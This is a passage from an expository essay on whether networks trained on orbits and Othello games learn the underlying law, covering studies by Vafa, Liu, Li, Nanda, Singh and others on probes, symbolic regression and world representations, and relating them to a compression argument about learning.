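The length of the rule affects training less directly. Division modulo 113 and division modulo 197 have equally short programs, apart from the number itself, but training doesn't search through programs in order of length. A network learns a rule only if gradient descent can build it up through small changes to the weights. If a short rule is hard to learn this way, as with 48 steps of the cellular automaton rule 30, the network may learn a longer approximation or no model at all.

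Language models usually train on much of their text only once or a few times, so a rule the network can learn quickly has a clear advantage over a table. The advantage is smaller when outcomes depend mostly on chance, and other uses of the same weights may then reduce the loss more.

Noise also limits what we can conclude from the grokking experiments. The rule for modular division predicts every answer exactly, so a network that has learned it gains almost nothing from memorizing the answers as well. The law of fall leaves 3 bits of corrections per drop, so a network that trains on the same 1,000 drops many times can learn the law and still lower its training loss by memorizing the corrections.

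## Whether networks trained on lawful data recover the law

Planetary orbits are a favourable case for the argument that compression leads a network to the process behind its data. Simulated orbits contain no noise, the law of gravitation fits on one line, and the same law covers every planet. But people who say that a network has learned the law can mean three different things:

- The network predicts accurately.
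- Its activations contain the state of the system, such as a planet's position and velocity, in a form that researchers can decode.
- It uses one compact law in every case, including on new tasks.

Accurate prediction doesn't establish either of the other claims. A network could also track a system's state with many special rules instead of one law.

### Accurate orbits and five laws of gravitation

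In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. To turn the orbits into tokens, they rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 values, about 2 million kilometres apart. The network learned to predict each planet's next position, a week or six months ahead.

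The network's predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means that the predictions account for all the variation in the outcomes. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast that repeats the planet's last position. After 100 steps, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

To test whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, Vafa and colleagues developed a method called the inductive-bias probe. A few examples are compatible with many rules, so the way a network extends them to new cases depends on what it has already learned. In Newtonian mechanics, what happens next depends on the state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A network that has learned the mechanics should therefore treat two situations alike if their states are nearly the same. The probe has five steps:

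1. Pick a simple quantity, a weighted sum of the numbers in the state, and calculate it for one point in each of 100 sequences.
2. Train a copy of the network on those 100 examples.
3. Use the copy to predict the quantity for a fixed set of new points.
4. Repeat this for 100 different quantities, starting from the original network each time.
5. For each pair of new points, measure how closely the predictions agree across all the copies, and compare the result with that of a simple model that receives the true state.

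The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones. If it had extrapolated from the state, its predictions would have matched each other for the same pairs of points as the simple model's predictions did.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the network to predict the force itself. They started with the planets of our own solar system and supplied the true force at 1% of the points. The network's predictions at the other points were poor. Next, they trained it on the size of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems, and used symbolic regression, a search for short formulas that fit the data, to find the law behind its predictions. They did this for five samples, which they call galaxies:

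| Source of the forces | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Network, galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Network, galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Network, galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Network, galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Network, galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance r. When a simple model received the true state and the same training examples, the search found Newton's law in all five samples.

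Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. That may be too strong, because all five samples come from the same fine-tuned network. If its predictions follow no short formula, a search restricted to short formulas could easily return a different one for each sample. The results are good evidence that the network's predicted forces don't follow Newton's law, but weaker evidence that the network uses five different laws.

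Another difficulty is the planet's mass. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but the mass hardly affects its orbit, just as heavy and light balls fall alike. The shortest description of the orbits would therefore leave out the planets' masses, and a network can't learn masses from positions that don't reveal them. This explains only part of the failure. For our solar system, Vafa and colleagues cancelled the mass by rescaling the forces in each orbit so that the largest was 1, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and its predictions gave the formula m₁/e^r.

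### Language models that have read about the law

General-purpose language models have trained on many texts that state Newton's law, so they don't need to discover it. Vafa and colleagues gave three of them (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions of a planet, with the star at the origin, and an "outcome" for ten of the positions. The models had to predict the other 440 outcomes without being told that "outcome" meant the size of the force.

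With Newton's law, one known outcome is enough to calculate the others on the same orbit. In the paper's printed prompt, the outcome at position (−26.06, −7.01) is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying it by the squared distance from the star, about 728, gives 0.0212, and this product should be the same everywhere on the orbit. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is about 657, so the outcome should be 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

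Most of the models' predictions were poor. Symbolic regression gave simpler formulas than it did for the orbit network, though that may be because the test was smaller, covering only five solar systems. These models could surely have quoted Newton's law if asked, so they failed to recognise that it applied. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

### What it took to get a force

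Some networks have recovered the law of gravitation from orbits, but Vafa and colleagues point out that the design of one such network already included Newton's laws of motion. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for more general changes that would let an ordinary transformer recover the law, and found three problems.

The first was the network's representation of space. Each of the 7,000 possible values of a coordinate had its own list of 768 numbers. These numbers were random at the start of training, so neighbouring values began as unrelated as distant ones. In the trained network that Vafa's team had released, Liu and colleagues could recover the coordinates from these lists with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clusters. A network that represents positions this poorly can't reliably calculate distances or a force that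 depends on them.

In a simpler experiment with sine waves, the error in the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of possible values and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the precision of the coordinates therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the network exact coordinates instead of tokens, but that made its predictions unstable. When the network generated a long orbit from its own predictions, small errors accumulated until the planet fell into the star or flew away. Adding random noise to the input positions during training made the network better at correcting such errors. With the right amount of noise, exact coordinates gave better predictions than tokens for every size of training set the researchers tried.

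The network still hadn't learned a precise representation of the force. The remaining problem was the length of its context, meaning the number of earlier positions it could use. For a short time step Δt, Newton's law gives the next position from only the last two:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM Δt² r(t) / |r(t)|³

Here M is the star's mass and G the gravitational constant. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last one adds the pull of gravity. Liu and colleagues therefore trained networks with different context lengths and used linear probes, which look for a quantity as a weighted sum of a network's activations:

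| Context length | R² for the force | R² for the shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With a long context, the network seems to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue it, as Kepler did before Newton. With a short context, it seems to calculate a force. At intermediate lengths, the results changed gradually between the two.

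These experiments were easier than the original ones because every star had the same mass. In the original data, the stars ranged from 0.5 to 5 solar masses, and a network would need at least a third position to work out how strongly a star pulls. Liu and colleagues also didn't repeat the force training or the inductive-bias probe, and they didn't change the decoded force to see whether the predictions changed. Their result supports the claim that the force is decodable, but doesn't show that the network would use the same law on a new task.

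### Whether the ellipse is a failure

Liu and colleagues describe the long-context network as a curve-fitter and the short-context network as a physicist. They suspect that only a network that learned the mechanism could predict situations very different from its training data. But the ellipse describes these orbits about as well as the force does.

Both descriptions need four numbers for a planet moving in a plane around a known star. In Newton's version, these are two for the starting position and two for the velocity. In Kepler's, they are the size of the ellipse, its eccentricity (how elongated it is), its orientation and the planet's starting point on it. Both also need a short program. Newton's calculates the pull of gravity and moves the planet forward in small steps, while Kepler's solves

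M = E − e sin E

where M now stands for an angle that grows steadily with time, e is the eccentricity, and E is an angle that gives the planet's place on the ellipse. Neither program leaves a residual. Kepler's can jump to any date without calculating the steps in between, which is an advantage for a predictor with limited computation. In fact, Vafa and colleagues used Kepler's equation to generate their orbits, so a network that learned to do the same would have recovered the program behind its data.

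The networks with long contexts, which fitted ellipses, also had lower errors, which Liu and colleagues attribute to these networks' greater robustness to noise. Suppose each coordinate has an error of 0.1, the amount of training noise that worked best in one of their tests. Extending a straight line through two such positions gives an error of about 0.22 in each coordinate, while gravity moves a planet at distance 1 by only 0.04 per step. An ellipse fitted to 100 positions averages out much of this noise. Fitting an ellipse therefore gave a lower training loss, and the network learned the force only when the researchers restricted its context, which made its predictions worse.

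Newton's law becomes the shorter description when it covers more kinds of motion. If planets pull on one another, their orbits are no longer exact ellipses. Newton's program needs only the planets' masses to account for this, while Kepler's needs a growing list of corrections. This is why astronomers calculate forces for their ephemerides. Newton's law also covers tides and falling balls. Neither study included any of these cases, so the Keplerian solution isn't evidence against the compression argument.

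The ellipse doesn't explain the earlier study's poor force predictions, though, because the rescaled forces in our solar system depended only on the planet's position, which was in the input. The blurred map of space is a more likely cause.

### The board inside Othello networks

The best evidence that predictive training can produce a decodable state comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must enclose at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line, and the enclosed discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of moves such as "C4", without the board or the rules.

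Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in randomly generated legal games of Othello. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorization of whole games, they trained another network on data that left out every game beginning with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games. That network's error rate on the omitted games was 0.02%.

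They then trained probes to read the board from the network's activations. The best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% for a network with random weights. This shows only that the activations contained information about the board, so they also tested whether the network used it. They changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc, then checked the network's predictions against the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors, down from 2.68 without the change. The method worked even for boards that can't occur in a legal game.

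Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler version of the same representation. The network records each occupied square as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. With these labels, a linear probe was more than 99% accurate, and adding a single vector to the activations at each layer was enough to change a disc's colour in the representation. After this change, the network made 0.10 errors on average.

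But the board representation doesn't explain everything the network does. In the second half of the game, the network often computed the right moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler calculations may be enough when few squares are empty. Changing the board representation still changed the predictions in these positions, so the network probably uses several methods at once.

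### One board, many local rules

A person following an Othello game updates the board after every move with one rule for flipping discs. The network can't do this, because it has eight layers and a game can have 60 moves. It has to calculate the board and the legal moves in a different way.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one neuron found in earlier work. If a player has just moved to A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This rule covers one part of the board and is sometimes wrong, because it ignores who owns the discs on B4 and C4. Other parts of the network then have to correct the mistake.

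To find such rules automatically, Singh and colleagues fitted each neuron's activity with a short decision tree, a series of up to four questions about the board and the last move. In the sixth of the eight layers, the trees fitted 913 of the 2,048 neurons well (R² above 0.7). Many of these neurons respond to a particular line of discs that makes a particular move legal. For squares away from the centre, switching off the neurons for one line reduced the move's probability to under 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases. When a different line made the same move legal, the probability fell that far in only 0.8% of cases.

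The neurons therefore do roughly what the trees describe, but the network has other ways to reach the same prediction. About half the neurons in that layer don't fit a short tree, and some parts of the network seem to track flipped discs in ways that aren't rule-based. Together, the local rules resemble the catalogue of travelling patterns in the cellular automaton experiments, because they replace a short law that the network can't easily run.

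The network seems to have a single linear representation of the board, even though it uses many local rules to compute it. When Singh and colleagues removed the directions in the activations that encode the board and trained a new linear probe on what remained, accuracy fell to 33%, the same as guessing. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) makes a related distinction, objecting that the decoded board lacks the mechanism that generates the moves.

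In *MetaOthello* (2026), Chawla, Hall and Lovato separate the board from the rules by training each network on two versions of Othello. In one variant, a move flips only the outermost enclosed discs, and in another, it removes enclosed discs from the board. The networks learned both games almost perfectly. Using a probe trained on ordinary Othello to change a network's representation of the board in a variant worked nearly as well as using one trained on that variant, so the networks represented the board in much the same way under different rules. Chawla and colleagues also found a part of the network that selects which rules to apply when the moves so far are legal in both games.

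### The board on a new task

A network that represents the Othello board internally doesn't necessarily use that representation to learn a new task. Vafa and colleagues applied their probe to Othello by giving each board a random label of 0 or 1 and training copies of a network on 100 labelled examples. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that generalises from the board should give those sequences the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, their transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703. An untrained transformer scored 0.708, so training on the game hadn't improved the score.

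The transformer also failed to distinguish many different boards, especially boards with the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to output the whole board, the predicted boards often contained mistakes but still had the same legal moves as the true boards. They conclude that the networks recover "enough of" the board to calculate the next move.

Random labels are a harsh test because a learner biased towards giving similar boards similar labels will do badly. The same study found much better results on more natural tasks. A transformer identified which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy when it had first been trained on Othello, and 75% when it had not. What it learned from the game therefore transferred to some new questions about the board.

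### Which claim follows from compression

The compression argument implies almost by definition that a trained network will predict accurately, because the training loss is the code length of the next token. It gives reason to expect a decodable state only if calculating that state is a good way to predict. In Othello, the legal moves depend on the discs, so tracking the discs saves many bits. But distinguishing two boards with the same legal moves doesn't help predict the next move, and estimating a planet's mass doesn't help predict its orbit when the mass hardly affects it.

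In a two-part code, the preference for one compact law comes from the length of the model. The usual training loss leaves this length out, but including it would make very little difference in Othello. There are 960 ways for a line of discs to make a move legal on the 60 playable squares. Listing each takes about 12 bits for the square, the direction and the number of discs, or about 11,500 bits in total. A program could replace the list with one rule of perhaps 500 bits. But the network has 25 million parameters, and at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, it has room for about 90 million bits. The training games contain up to 1.2 billion moves, so the shorter rule would save only about 0.00001 bits per move. Which solution a network learns therefore depends more on what its architecture can compute and what it can learn quickly.
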